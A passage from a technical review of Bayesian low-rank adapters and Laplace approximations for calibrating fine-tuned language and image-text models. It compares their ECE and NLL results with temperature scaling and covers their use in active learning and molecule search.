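Yang and colleagues also tested Laplace-LoRA on Mistral-7B, another language model from 2023. It reduced NLL on all six sets but raised the ECE from 16.1 to 21.8 points on ARC-Challenge and from 8.5 to 21.6 on ARC-Easy. With Laplace-LoRA, the model answered 89.4 per cent of the ARC-Easy questions correctly. Confidence can't exceed 100 per cent, so overconfidence can account for at most 10.6 points of the ECE, and at least 11 points must come from underconfidence. The method lowered the model's confidence too much, as the last-layer Laplace approximation probably did with the MNIST classifier of Kristiadi and colleagues.

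On RoBERTa-base, a much smaller model, Laplace-LoRA lowered the ECE on six text-classification tasks. However, it was the best of the methods tested on only one task, and dropout or an average of recent checkpoints did better on the other five.

The results also depended on how the curvature was approximated. A diagonal approximation, which ignores all correlations between weights, raised the ECE on BoolQ from 4.0 to 17.0 points instead of lowering it. But when Yang and colleagues chose the prior using held-out questions, the diagonal version did about as well as the Kronecker-factored one on several datasets. So the diagonal approximation may fail mainly because it gives a poor value of $\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is chosen using the evidence.

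### Questions on new subjects

To test the method on data other than its fine-tuning data, Yang and colleagues took the model trained on OpenBookQA and gave it questions from ARC and from four subject areas of MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

| Test questions | Accuracy, point estimate | ECE, point estimate | ECE, Laplace-LoRA | NLL, point estimate | NLL, Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
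| OpenBookQA (familiar) | 78.7% | 16.1 | 6.4 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| ARC-Challenge | 67.9% | 22.2 | 8.8 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.7% | 15.8 | 6.2 | 1.04 | 0.70 |
| Computer science | 42.0% | 34.2 | 15.8 | 1.90 | 1.35 |
| Engineering | 41.2% | 38.4 | 25.5 | 2.19 | 1.58 |
| Law | 37.4% | 35.2 | 24.7 | 2.12 | 1.74 |
| Health | 48.3% | 34.2 | 17.9 | 2.09 | 1.50 |

Calibration improved on every subject, and it improved as much on ARC as on the familiar questions, but much of the error on MMLU remained. On engineering, law and health, the model's loss with the Laplace approximation was higher than the 1.39 it would have had if it had given each of the four answers a probability of 25 per cent. Its accuracy on these subjects was still above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

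The method seems to have lowered confidence more on most of the unfamiliar subjects than on OpenBookQA. If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, average confidence fell from about 95 to 85 per cent on OpenBookQA, from about 73 to 62 per cent on law, and by about 15 points on each of the other three MMLU subjects.

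Temperature scaling would have had a similar effect. If a model divides the rest of its probability equally among the three other answers, a temperature that reduces a confidence of 95 per cent to 85 per cent also reduces 80 per cent to about 66 and 73 per cent to about 59. These figures are rough because they apply the formula to averages, but they provide little evidence that Laplace-LoRA detected law questions as unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues describe temperature scaling as very competitive in a separate comparison that allowed held-out data.

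The shift is also modest. Every test item is a multiple-choice question in English with a correct answer among four options, and the pretraining data probably included a good deal of text on law and medicine. Yang and colleagues didn't test random characters or questions with no correct option, and they didn't report AUROC. The experiment therefore shows that the method improves calibration on other multiple-choice questions, but not how confident the model would be arbitrarily far from its training data.

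### Does the ReLU guarantee explain the gain?

The confidence limit that Kristiadi and colleagues proved for ReLU networks probably did not contribute to the results on LLaMA-2-7B.

None of these tests used enlarged inputs, and the method worked very well on questions from the same source as the training data, where the theorem doesn't help. LLaMA-2-7B also normalises its vectors, so the growth in logit variance that the proof relies on has a limit.

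The theorem also covers last-layer Laplace, but that version hardly changed the ECE on Winogrande-medium, OpenBookQA or BoolQ. Yang and colleagues found that almost all of the spread in the full method's logits came from adapter weights below the output layer. When they fitted a Gaussian to the last layer alone and used the marginal likelihood to choose its prior, the logits varied far less.

When they instead tuned the last-layer prior on held-out questions, the variance rose sharply and calibration became reasonable. So the size of the logit variance on ordinary questions seems to matter more than which layers it comes from or how it would grow along a ray. Results from covering only some of the layers support this. A Gaussian over the adapters in eight layers reduced the ECE on Winogrande-small to 6.4 points, and on OpenBookQA, covering 24 layers gave a lower ECE than covering all layers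 (3.7 points compared with 6.4).

A simpler explanation is that many sets of adapter weights fit a few hundred training questions about equally well. Those sets disagree on new questions, so averaging over them lowers confidence. This argument doesn't assume ReLU units or inputs of unlimited size, but without those assumptions it gives no guarantee about inputs far from the training data.

### Cost and later language models

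Fitting the Gaussian takes little extra memory or time. Yang and colleagues report using about 1 to 5 per cent more memory than ordinary adapter training. On BoolQ, for example, peak memory rose from 10.48 to 10.93 gigabytes. Training time rose by 2 to 14 per cent, but they computed the curvature ten times per run and estimate that computing it once would add about 1 per cent.

Prediction is harder because the user must run a backward pass through the network for each new question to obtain $J$, which ordinary prediction doesn't require. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) lists this and the memory used by the Kronecker factors as limits on the method's use where computing resources are scarce. The backward pass also requires access to the model's weights, so the method can't be applied to a model that a company offers only through a text interface.

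LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B are now old models. Later researchers have mostly kept the idea of a distribution over adapter weights but dropped the Laplace approximation. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *Bayesian-LoRA* that another kind of Bayesian adapter, which learns its uncertainty during training, cut ECE by up to 84 per cent on models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. This suggests that fine-tuning on small datasets still causes overconfidence in larger models. Training the adapter takes about 1.2 times the resources needed for an ordinary one.

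*Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also uses the Kronecker-factored curvature, but without adapters. It computes the curvature at a fixed checkpoint of a diffusion language model, which fills in tokens over several rounds instead of writing them from left to right.

### The same approximation on image-text models

*Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (Baumann, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies a Laplace approximation to CLIP without fine-tuning it. The method places a Gaussian over the two projection matrices that produce the final image and text vectors, and leaves the encoders before them fixed. It is a last-layer method, unlike Laplace-LoRA, and uses pretraining data.

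CLIP's training loss compares each image with all the captions in a batch, so the examples lack the independence that the usual derivation requires. Baumann and colleagues therefore treat the images as independent given the captions, and the captions as independent given the images. They estimate the Kronecker factors from about 328,000 image-caption pairs from LAION-400M, the public dataset their CLIP models were trained on, and use a multiplier $\tau$ to compensate for using only a small part of the dataset.

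If $\phi$ is the feature vector that the image encoder produces and $P$ is the fitted projection, the projected vector is Gaussian:

$$g \sim \mathcal{N}\Bigl(P\phi,\; \bigl(\phi^{\top}\tilde R^{-1}\phi\bigr)\,\tilde G^{-1}\Bigr)$$

$\tilde R$ and $\tilde G$ are the Kronecker factors, adjusted for $\tau$ and the prior. The number $\phi^{\top}\tilde R^{-1}\phi$ is large when the features point in directions that the pretraining images rarely covered. Text vectors get a similar distribution.

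Uncertainty then lowers the similarity between image and text. If both mean vectors have length 1 and the variances of the image vector's entries sum to 0.21, the expected similarity is divided by $\sqrt{1.21} = 1.1$. Suppose the similarities to two class names are 0.30 and 0.26 before this division, and the model multiplies similarities by 100 to get logits. The gap between the logits falls from 4 to 3.64, and the confidence falls from 98.2 to 97.4 per cent.

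The similarities also have a variance. With 512 entries of equal variance and no uncertainty about the text, each logit has a variance of about 3.4, which lowers the confidence to about 91.5 per cent. The confidence calculation uses a shortcut that ignores covariances, and Yang and colleagues found this shortcut less reliable than sampling.

#### Results for CLIP and SigLIP

Baumann and colleagues tested a base-size CLIP model and SigLIP, a similar model that Google trained on private data with a different loss. The table gives the ECE of both models without fine-tuning, in percentage points.

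| Test images | CLIP | CLIP with Laplace | SigLIP | SigLIP with Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 6.6 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Food | 3.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings and other renderings) | 5.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 11.5 | 3.6 | 12.7 | 9.6 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 8.7 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 1.1 |

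For CLIP, calibration improved on all seven collections, and the ECE was lower than with temperature scaling on each. NLL improved only slightly, for instance from 0.97 to 0.95 on CIFAR-100. For SigLIP, calibration got worse on four collections. Three of these had an ECE below 2 points to begin with, so there was little miscalibration for softer predictions to correct.

Another reason could be that SigLIP's training data is private, so Baumann and colleagues had to estimate its curvature from LAION images. But using substitute data doesn't necessarily hurt calibration, since the ECE fell further on five of the seven sets when they estimated CLIP's curvature from a different collection, CC12M.

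The amount of softening depends on $\tau$, which Baumann and colleagues chose by minimising NLL on labelled ImageNet photographs. A larger $\tau$ stands for more data and gives a narrower Gaussian, and so less softening. As $\tau$ rose from 1 to 9, the ECE on CIFAR-100 rose from 2.6 to 5.3 points, most of the way back to the untreated model's 6.3. They describe performance as stable over this range, which is true of accuracy and NLL but not of calibration. Choosing $\tau$ is therefore partly like fitting a temperature, although the Gaussian can still soften the predictions for some images more than others.

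The extra computation adds less than 5 per cent to the running time of the base-size model and less than 1 per cent to that of the largest. Prediction needs no backward pass, because the uncertainty in a single linear projection has an exact formula.

Two further tests used less familiar images. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that mislead image classifiers, the treated CLIP model had an ECE of 0.23, presumably meaning 23 points. This was lower than the untreated model's ECE but still large. On sketches of ImageNet classes, the treated model's ECE was 8 points, the lowest of the methods tested.

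Baumann and colleagues also took one image and its description and gradually damaged both, covering parts of the image with grey squares and replacing letters with "x". The expected similarity generally fell and its variance rose, as one would want far from the data, although the similarity rose slightly after the first replaced letter. One example can't establish a pattern. They suggest that the method could be used to detect unfamiliar inputs, but they did not test this.

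## Experiments with other Bayesian adapters

Laplace-LoRA fits a Gaussian around an adapter after ordinary training. Later methods also average over random adapter weights, but differ in which numbers are random and when they set the amount of randomness. Researchers have tested several of them on the question sets Yang and colleagues used, which makes the results easier to compare. On unfamiliar subjects, two of the newer methods lower confidence roughly as much as a single temperature would. Some evidence suggests that ensembles of adapters, and perhaps a method from 2026, do more.

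### Several sets of weights

The simplest design is a LoRA ensemble, which averages the predictions of several adapters trained from different random starts. Lin and colleagues count 4.48 million weights in an ordinary adapter for LLaMA-2-7B, so an ensemble of three has 8.96 million more weights than a single adapter.

SWAG-LoRA needs only one training run. It records the adapter's weights at intervals as training proceeds and fits a Gaussian to them. A new set of weights is then

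$$\theta = \bar\theta + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\, s \odot z_1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\, D z_2$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the average of the recorded weights, $s$ holds the standard deviation of each weight, $D$ holds the last $K$ deviations from the average, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are standard Gaussian noise. With $K = 10$, this takes 11 extra numbers per weight, or about 49 million in all. The spread reflects how far the weights wander during one run, which depends on the learning rate as well as the data.

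### Learning a variance during training

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, learn the size of the randomness together with the weights. In the adapter's product $BA$, BLoB keeps $B$ fixed at prediction time and makes every entry of $A$ an independent Gaussian:

$$A_{kj} \sim \mathcal{N}(M_{kj},\, \Omega_{kj}^2)$$

$B$ starts at zero, so noise in $A$ has no effect at first and a larger one as $B$ grows. If $B$ were random too, the model's output would fluctuate heavily early in training. The method stores one extra number for each entry of $A$. Rank-8 adapters on the queries and values of 32 layers and on the output layer have 65 $A$ matrices with 32,768 entries each, which adds 2.13 million numbers.

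Training minimises the average loss under this noise plus a penalty for departing from a Gaussian prior with standard deviation $\sigma_p$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{A}\bigl[-\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid A, B)\bigr] + \frac{1}{2\sigma_p^2}\bigl(\|M\|^2 + \|\Omega\|^2\bigr) - \sum_{k,j}\log \Omega_{kj}$$

If the loss has curvature $h$ in one weight, noise of size $\Omega$ raises the average loss by about $\frac{1}{2}h\Omega^2$. The total is then lowest at $\Omega^2 = 1/(h + 1/\sigma_p^2)$, the same variance that a Laplace approximation gives a single weight. With the prior used for LLaMA-2-7B, $\sigma_p = 0.2$, a weight that the data do not constrain ($h = 0$) has a standard deviation of 0.2, and one with a curvature of 75 has 0.1. Unlike Laplace-LoRA, this method adds noise during training, which also moves $M$ towards values where noise raises the loss less.

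The variance may not reach this optimum. Wang and colleagues start it close to zero. When they trained on the penalty alone, it took nearly 100,000 steps to converge with the usual parameterisation and about 5,000 with theirs, $\Omega = G^2$. Their main experiments last 5,000 steps, so the length of training probably affects how uncertain the model ends up.

To make a prediction, BLoB draws ten sets of weights and averages the resulting probabilities. The table gives the ECE on LLaMA-2-7B in percentage points. It also includes a version of BLoB that discards the variances after training and uses only $M$.

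| Question set | Plain adapter | BLoB, mean weights only | BLoB, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 29.8 | 20.6 | 9.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 29.0 | 20.6 | 9.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.1 | 9.4 | 3.6 |
| Winogrande-medium | 20.6 | 11.2 | 3.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 12.6 | 8.4 | 3.8 |
| BoolQ | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Between 39 and 53 per cent of BLoB's improvement remains when it predicts with a single set of weights. A large part of its benefit therefore comes from ordinary regularisation, and only the rest comes from averaging over weights. The regularisation comes from noise during training, which keeps the adapter from overfitting.

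The comparison also shows that the same baseline can give very different results when different groups run it. Wang and colleagues reran Laplace-LoRA with the same settings on all six datasets and got an ECE of 33.3 points on ARC-Easy, where Yang and colleagues had reported 5.4. The rerun model was 80 per cent accurate, so overconfidence could account for at most 20 of those points, and the model must have been badly underconfident.

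### Fewer random numbers

ScalaBL, the method of *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, has far fewer random quantities. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ terms, one per rank, and ScalaBL multiplies each term by a random factor:

$$W = W_0 + B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A, \qquad s_k \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

It learns a mean and a variance for each of the $r$ factors. For the 65 adapted matrices above, that is 1,040 numbers instead of BLoB's 2.13 million. However, every sampled model uses the same $r$ directions, so the models can differ only in the strengths of those directions. DALorRA, from 2026, also works rank by rank, but masks terms instead of rescaling them. Stiefel-Bayes adapters, also from 2026, put the distribution on matrices whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1.

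Bayesian-LoRA, the method of Lin and colleagues, borrows from sparse Gaussian processes, which summarise a large random object by a few "inducing" values. Behind each of the two adapter matrices is a random 9-by-9 matrix $U$. To sample $A$, the method draws 81 Gaussian numbers, passes them through a learned invertible map that can bend the Gaussian into other shapes, and expands the result:

$$A = T_r\, U\, T_c + \lambda\,\varepsilon_A$$

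$T_r$ and $T_c$ are learned matrices, $\varepsilon_A$ is Gaussian noise with a learned covariance, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the noise. $B$ has its own $U$ and matrices. The adapter has 4.9 million trainable parameters, 0.42 million more than an ordinary one. Training takes 1.23 times as long as with an ordinary adapter, and prediction takes 1.5 times as long with two samples and 2.8 times as long with four.

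This Gaussian process describes weights and has no kernel that compares an input with the training examples. It therefore lacks the property that motivated SNGP, uncertainty that grows with distance from the training features. The designers also limit the noise by capping $\lambda$ at 0.03 in their experiments on multiple-choice questions, although the penalty on $\lambda$ keeps falling until $\lambda$ reaches 1.

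### Searching for the noise afterwards

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, leave a finished adapter's weights alone and ask how much noise it can bear. Their method (TFB) first rewrites the adapter with a singular value decomposition, $B = U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)\,V^{\top}$, so that $BA = B'A'$ with $B' = U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)$ and $A' = V^{\top}A$. It then adds noise to row $i$ of $A'$ with standard deviation

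$$\Omega_{ij} = \frac{\sigma_q}{d_i}$$

A single number, $\sigma_q$, controls the noise in every adapter. TFB searches for the largest $\sigma_q$ that changes the loss on a reference set by no more than a tolerance. In the main experiments, the reference set is 500 training questions labelled with the adapter's own answers, so the search needs no correct answers. The tolerance is 0.3 per cent of the loss, and the search, which needs no gradients, halves the range from 0.001 to 0.015 five times.

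Shi and colleagues prove that, if the loss is convex in $\sigma_q$ near zero, this search has the same solution as a form of variational inference, which BLoB uses for training. But the equivalence holds for some weight on the penalty term that depends on the tolerance. The tolerance is a free choice, and it determines how far confidence falls, much as the temperature does in temperature scaling.

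For a layer input $h$, the noise in the output is $U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)\,E h$, where $E$ is the noise in $A'$. The factors $d_i$ cancel, so each of the $r$ output directions receives noise with standard deviation $\sigma_q\|h\|$. In LLaMA models, the inputs to the queries, the values and the output layer are normalised, so apart from the learned gains, $\|h\|$ is about $\sqrt{4{,}096} = 64$ for every input. With $\sigma_q = 0.0045$, a typical result of the search, the standard deviation is about 0.29, whether the input is a science question or a string of random characters.

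If only the output layer has noise, the gap between two answer letters has the same variance for every question. By the formula for the two-class case, averaging then divides every gap by the same number, which is temperature scaling. Shi and colleagues tested this last-layer version on the six question sets combined, using Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model from Meta. With ten samples, it cut the ECE from 4.7 to 1.1 points, as did noise in all the adapters. The last-layer version took 182 seconds to make its predictions and the full version took 1,114, compared with 118 for the plain adapter. A well-chosen temperature could therefore provide most of the gain on familiar questions.

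Shi and colleagues do show uncertainty growing with distance from the training data, but in a toy experiment. They fitted a network with 16 hidden units to 20 noisy points on the curve $y = x^3$, for $x$ between −4 and 4, and added noise to its weights. The predictions spread out more and more outside that range. Kristiadi and colleagues use the same mechanism in ReLU networks, but the normalised inputs of a large language model largely remove it.

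TFB's speed advantage is also limited to people who already have a trained adapter. On BoolQ, its search took 1,452 seconds, compared with 7,251 for training with BLoB, but training the adapter that the search starts from took another 6,489 seconds.

### Does confidence fall further on stranger questions?

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on OpenBookQA, then tested it on unfamiliar subjects using ARC and the college chemistry and physics questions from MMLU. The table again estimates average confidence as accuracy plus ECE. It also estimates how the plain adapter would do with a fixed temperature of 1.35, which gives it the same confidence as BLoB on OpenBookQA, assuming the three answers it didn't choose share the remaining probability equally.

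| Test questions | Accuracy, BLoB | Confidence, plain adapter | Confidence, BLoB | Confidence, plain adapter with $T = 1.35$ | Confidence, ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (familiar) | 82% | 94% | 85% | 85% | 95% |
| ARC-Challenge | 68% | 88% | 77% | 77% | 75% |
| ARC-Easy | 76% | 92% | 82% | 81% | 82% |
| Chemistry | 45% | 62% | 55% | 52% | 56% |
| Physics | 32% | 58% | 50% | 49% | 48% |

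Confidence falls on the harder subjects with both BLoB and the plain adapter. A single temperature reproduces BLoB's figures to within three points on every set. These calculations use averages, so they can't rule out differences between individual questions, but they give no evidence that BLoB detects that physics is unfamiliar.

The ensemble, by contrast, was as confident as the plain adapter on OpenBookQA but about 13 points less confident on ARC-Challenge and 10 points less on physics. A remedy for overconfidence far from the training data should behave this way. Separately trained adapters agree on questions like those they were trained on and can differ more elsewhere, whereas BLoB's independent noise can't represent such patterns across many weights. Another table in the same paper gives the ensemble's ECE on OpenBookQA as 15.3 points instead of 13.3, apparently because two rows were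 swapped. By either figure, the ensemble was no better calibrated than the plain adapter on that dataset.

Tests on Llama-3.1-8B by Shi and colleagues give some support. An ensemble of three had an ECE 1.6 points lower than the plain adapter's on OpenBookQA and 13.5 points lower on chemistry.

Results for TFB are mixed. When Shi and colleagues applied it to the mean weights from BLoB, confidence fell, by the same calculation, by 4 points on OpenBookQA, 8 on chemistry and 7 on physics. A fixed temperature that lowered confidence by 4 points on OpenBookQA would lower it by about 6 on each of the other two. On a plain adapter, however, TFB cut the ECE by 2.6 points on OpenBookQA and by 17.8 on chemistry, and the chemistry reduction is much larger than a single temperature would give. On an adapter trained with a weight decay of 0.00001, the reductions were 2.5 and 7.6 points. Such a small change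 in training should hardly matter, so the 17.8-point reduction may be partly due to chance, especially as the chemistry and physics sets have only about a hundred questions each.

A method can also score well on a large shift by being unsure about everything. In the same experiments, Laplace-LoRA had the lowest NLL on chemistry (1.27) and physics (1.28), but it raised NLL on OpenBookQA from 0.79 to 0.94. The plain adapter's NLL on chemistry was 1.91, so giving every answer equal probability, which yields 1.39, would have been a considerable improvement.

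Like the tests by Yang and colleagues, these include no random characters and no questions without a correct option.

### A comparison that includes temperature scaling

The main comparisons in *BLoB* and the TFB paper leave out temperature scaling, but Lin and colleagues include it. The table gives LLaMA-2-7B's ECE in percentage points, with early stopping, on questions like those used for fine-tuning.

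| Question set | Plain adapter | Temperature scaling | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 30.8 | 12.8 | 4.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 26.1 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.9 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Winogrande-medium | 24.9 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8 | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| BoolQ | 7.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The 84 per cent reduction that Lin and colleagues report is for Winogrande-small, relative to the plain adapter. Relative to temperature scaling, the reduction is 62 per cent, and temperature scaling did better on both ARC sets. On Winogrande-small, Bayesian-LoRA had an NLL of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for temperature scaling. Giving both answers equal probability would have produced an NLL of 0.69, so the model probably still made a few errors with very high confidence. Tuning the learning rate and weight decay reduced the NLL to 0.55.

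Some of the improvement may come from the training recipe. Lin and colleagues used label smoothing, which itself lowers confidence, and several of their baseline figures match those in earlier papers. For instance, almost all of their BLoB results on the six sets are the ones Wang and colleagues published.

The same problem affects the tests on new subjects, which repeat the design of Yang and colleagues. The plain adapter's figures on those subjects are identical to the ones Yang and colleagues reported after 5,000 training steps, but its OpenBookQA figure is the early-stopped one, an ECE of 9.8 points instead of 16.1. The adapter's row therefore seems to combine two training lengths, which exaggerates how much calibration deteriorates on new subjects without a remedy.

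Temperature scaling is the better yardstick. The confidences below are again accuracy plus ECE.

| Test questions | Temperature scaling: accuracy | Temperature scaling: confidence | Bayesian-LoRA: accuracy | Bayesian-LoRA: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (familiar) | 77.7% | 84.9% | 81.6% | 87.3% |
| Computer science | 43.5% | 59.9% | 46.3% | 57.4% |
| Engineering | 44.4% | 60.5% | 37.5% | 57.9% |
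| Law | 37.4% | 60.1% | 37.9% | 54.4% |
| Health | 47.7% | 65.1% | 50.6% | 63.5% |

Between OpenBookQA and the new subjects, confidence falls by 20 to 25 points with temperature scaling and by 24 to 33 points with Bayesian-LoRA, a difference of 4 to 8 points. Bayesian-LoRA therefore seems to respond somewhat to the shift itself, unlike BLoB. The evidence is weak, because the ECE of temperature scaling on these subjects varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the adapters in the two columns were trained differently.

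Lin and colleagues conclude that remedies fitted after training work well on similar data, while learning uncertainty during training works better under a large shift. Engineering is an exception in their results, with an ECE of 20.4 points for Bayesian-LoRA, 16.1 for temperature scaling and 12.8 for Laplace-LoRA. The remaining gaps between confidence and accuracy are large. On law, for example, Bayesian-LoRA answered 38 per cent of questions correctly with an average confidence of about 54 per cent.

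### Larger and newer models

Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger models on mathematics problems, where the model writes out its reasoning. On Qwen2.5-14B, Bayesian-LoRA cut the ECE from 12.2 to 5.8 points, while temperature scaling cut it only to 10.7. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Bayesian-LoRA cut it from 9.0 to 6.3 points. That model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so this result is weak evidence about scale.

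On multiple-choice questions, newer models have less calibration error to correct. On ARC-Challenge, a plain adapter had an ECE of 26.1 points on LLaMA-2-7B but only 4.3 on Qwen3-14B, which Bayesian-LoRA reduced to 3.3. Model size is one possible reason, and the amount of training data may be another. Shi and colleagues found ECEs of 4.3 to 5.1 points for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including LLaMA-2-7B, after training a single adapter per model on all six question sets together. Training on more than 20,000 questions seems to have prevented most of the overconfidence that comes from training on a few hundred.

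A Bayesian adapter can lower confidence only if its sampled models disagree, and they may disagree less when the underlying model is larger. The evidence for this effect of size is indirect. When Lin and colleagues trained Bayesian-LoRA on ARC-Easy with five random seeds on Qwen3-14B, accuracy stayed between 94.57 and 94.59 per cent and NLL between 0.1345 and 0.1349. On LLaMA-2-7B, the standard deviation between runs on the same question set was 0.3 percentage points for accuracy and 0.09 for NLL. Moving the adapters to other layers of Qwen3-14B also hardly changed the results.

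Lin and colleagues present this as stability. It could also mean that the pretrained model can already answer the questions and the adapter contributes little, so a distribution over adapter weights would capture little uncertainty. Runs with equal accuracy can still disagree on individual questions, so a direct test would compare the sampled models' answers question by question, on familiar and unfamiliar subjects, at several model sizes.

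## Tests in which uncertainty guides a decision

A single fitted temperature can compete well with Bayesian adapters on calibration. But it helps little with decisions that depend on comparing inputs, such as which question to pay an expert to label, which molecule to test next, or which of many candidate answers to show a user. Temperature scaling never changes which answer the model prefers for a given input, and it can't show whether the model is unsure because the data are noisy or because it has learned too little. Disagreement between several sampled models can distinguish these two causes.

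In the tests so far, a posterior seems to help when labels are scarce and when a reward model selects among thousands of answers. In searches for molecules and genes, the pretrained features mattered more than the posterior. Many of these tests lack a simple baseline that would show how much the posterior contributed.

### Measuring disagreement

The usual measure is BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which Houlsby and colleagues proposed in 2011. Let $p_s$ be the class probabilities from sampled model $s$, let $S$ be the number of samples, and let $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ be the entropy. The score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

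$$\mathrm{BALD}(x) = H\!\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} p_s\right) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} H(p_s)$$

The table applies it to two sampled models and a question with two possible answers.

| Case | First answer, model 1 | First answer, model 2 | Average | Entropy of average | Average entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both undecided | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Opposite answers | 95% | 5% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
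| Same answer, different confidence | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Both confident | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The average prediction of two models is 50 per cent both when each predicts 50 per cent and when they give opposite answers, and no temperature can separate the two cases. Another label provides little information if both models predict 50 per cent because the question is ambiguous, but if they give opposite answers, it shows which one is wrong.

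One weakness of BALD is that it is above zero when the models choose the same answer with different confidence, even though they agree on the decision. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports that a measure of disagreement about the most likely class worked better than a more general one for choosing which examples to label.

BALD is also zero when all the sampled models are confidently wrong in the same way. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses "invisible" for the part of a model's ignorance that doesn't show up as disagreement between ensemble members. It concludes that ensembles reveal a larger share of a model's ignorance as model size increases, but not all of it.

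### Choosing which questions to label

The active-learning experiment in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* uses a model's uncertainty to choose its own training data. Each question shows a plot of a mathematical function and asks which of four formulas produced it. The experiment starts with ten randomly chosen questions from a pool of 10,000, then repeats four steps:

1. Train a new adapter on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, for 1,000 steps, using only the questions labelled so far.
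2. Draw 1,000 unlabelled questions at random from the pool.
3. Score each one, by BALD for the Bayesian methods and by the entropy of the prediction for the point estimates.
4. Add the ten highest-scoring questions to the training set, with their labels.

Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA had a lower NLL than all the point estimates, including the temperature-scaled one. ScalaBL did especially well, and ensembles and TFB were also strong. BLoB did only about as well as dropout. The benchmark's designers suspect that Laplace-LoRA did badly because so few examples give a poor estimate of the curvature.

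Some of the gain probably comes from regularisation. With the benchmark's usual batch of four questions, 1,000 steps amount to 400 passes through the first ten questions, and still 40 passes once there are a hundred. A plain adapter trained for that long is likely to be badly overfitted. The designers themselves suggest that ScalaBL benefits from the regularising effect of its small random subspace. (The benchmark and ScalaBL share a lead author.)

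Regularisation can't explain the advantage of the ensemble or TFB, though, because the ensemble's members are ordinary adapters and TFB adds noise only after ordinary training. Their advantage must come from averaging over several models, choosing better questions, or both. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because each method both chooses its questions and makes the predictions. Training the same plain adapter on the questions that each method chose could separate them. The description of the experiment also mentions no run with randomly chosen questions, so it doesn't show that BALD chose better than chance.

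Other researchers have compared active with random selection when learning what people prefer, with mixed results:

- *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared the two within each Bayesian method. Ensembles and the Laplace approximation learned faster when they chose their own queries, but dropout gained nothing.
- *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) trained a linear output head on frozen features from Gemma 2, a language model from Google. Its selection method beat random selection and four other baselines at three labelling budgets. The judges were two other reward models, not people.
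- *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) chose pairs of answers by the language model's uncertainty and then by the difference in their rewards. It compared this with random choice at equal budgets, and its title gives the verdict. The paper suggests that simple baselines can be hard to beat when a model already has strong pretrained knowledge.

### Searching for molecules and genes

A chemist who can test only a few dozen of several thousand molecules has to choose between those with good predicted properties and those whose predictions are very uncertain. Bayesian optimisation makes this choice using a surrogate, a model that predicts a molecule's property and gives an uncertainty. In Thompson sampling, a form of Bayesian optimisation, one draws a random function from the surrogate's posterior, tests the molecule with the highest value under that function, adds the result to the data and repeats.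 A molecule with a mediocre prediction but a large variance therefore sometimes gets tested.

*A Sober Look at LLMs for Material Discovery* (Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models help with this. Kristiadi also led the 2020 work on overconfidence in ReLU networks. The 2024 paper used six search problems, such as finding materials for solar cells or flow batteries, with simulators in place of laboratory measurements. The surrogate was a small ReLU network with a Laplace approximation, and its input was a fixed feature vector for each molecule.

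Features from three general-purpose models (T5, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B) tended to do worse than a simple baseline, the Morgan fingerprint, which lists the chemical fragments in a molecule as 1,024 bits. Features from transformers trained on chemistry generally did better than those from the general-purpose models. All these features were tested with the same kind of surrogate, so the differences come from the features and not from the posterior. Knowledge of ordinary language seems to have mattered little. MolFormer, which has 44 million parameters and was trained on 100 million molecules, did slightly better on average than T5-Chem, a language model with 220 million parameters trained on 33 million molecules.

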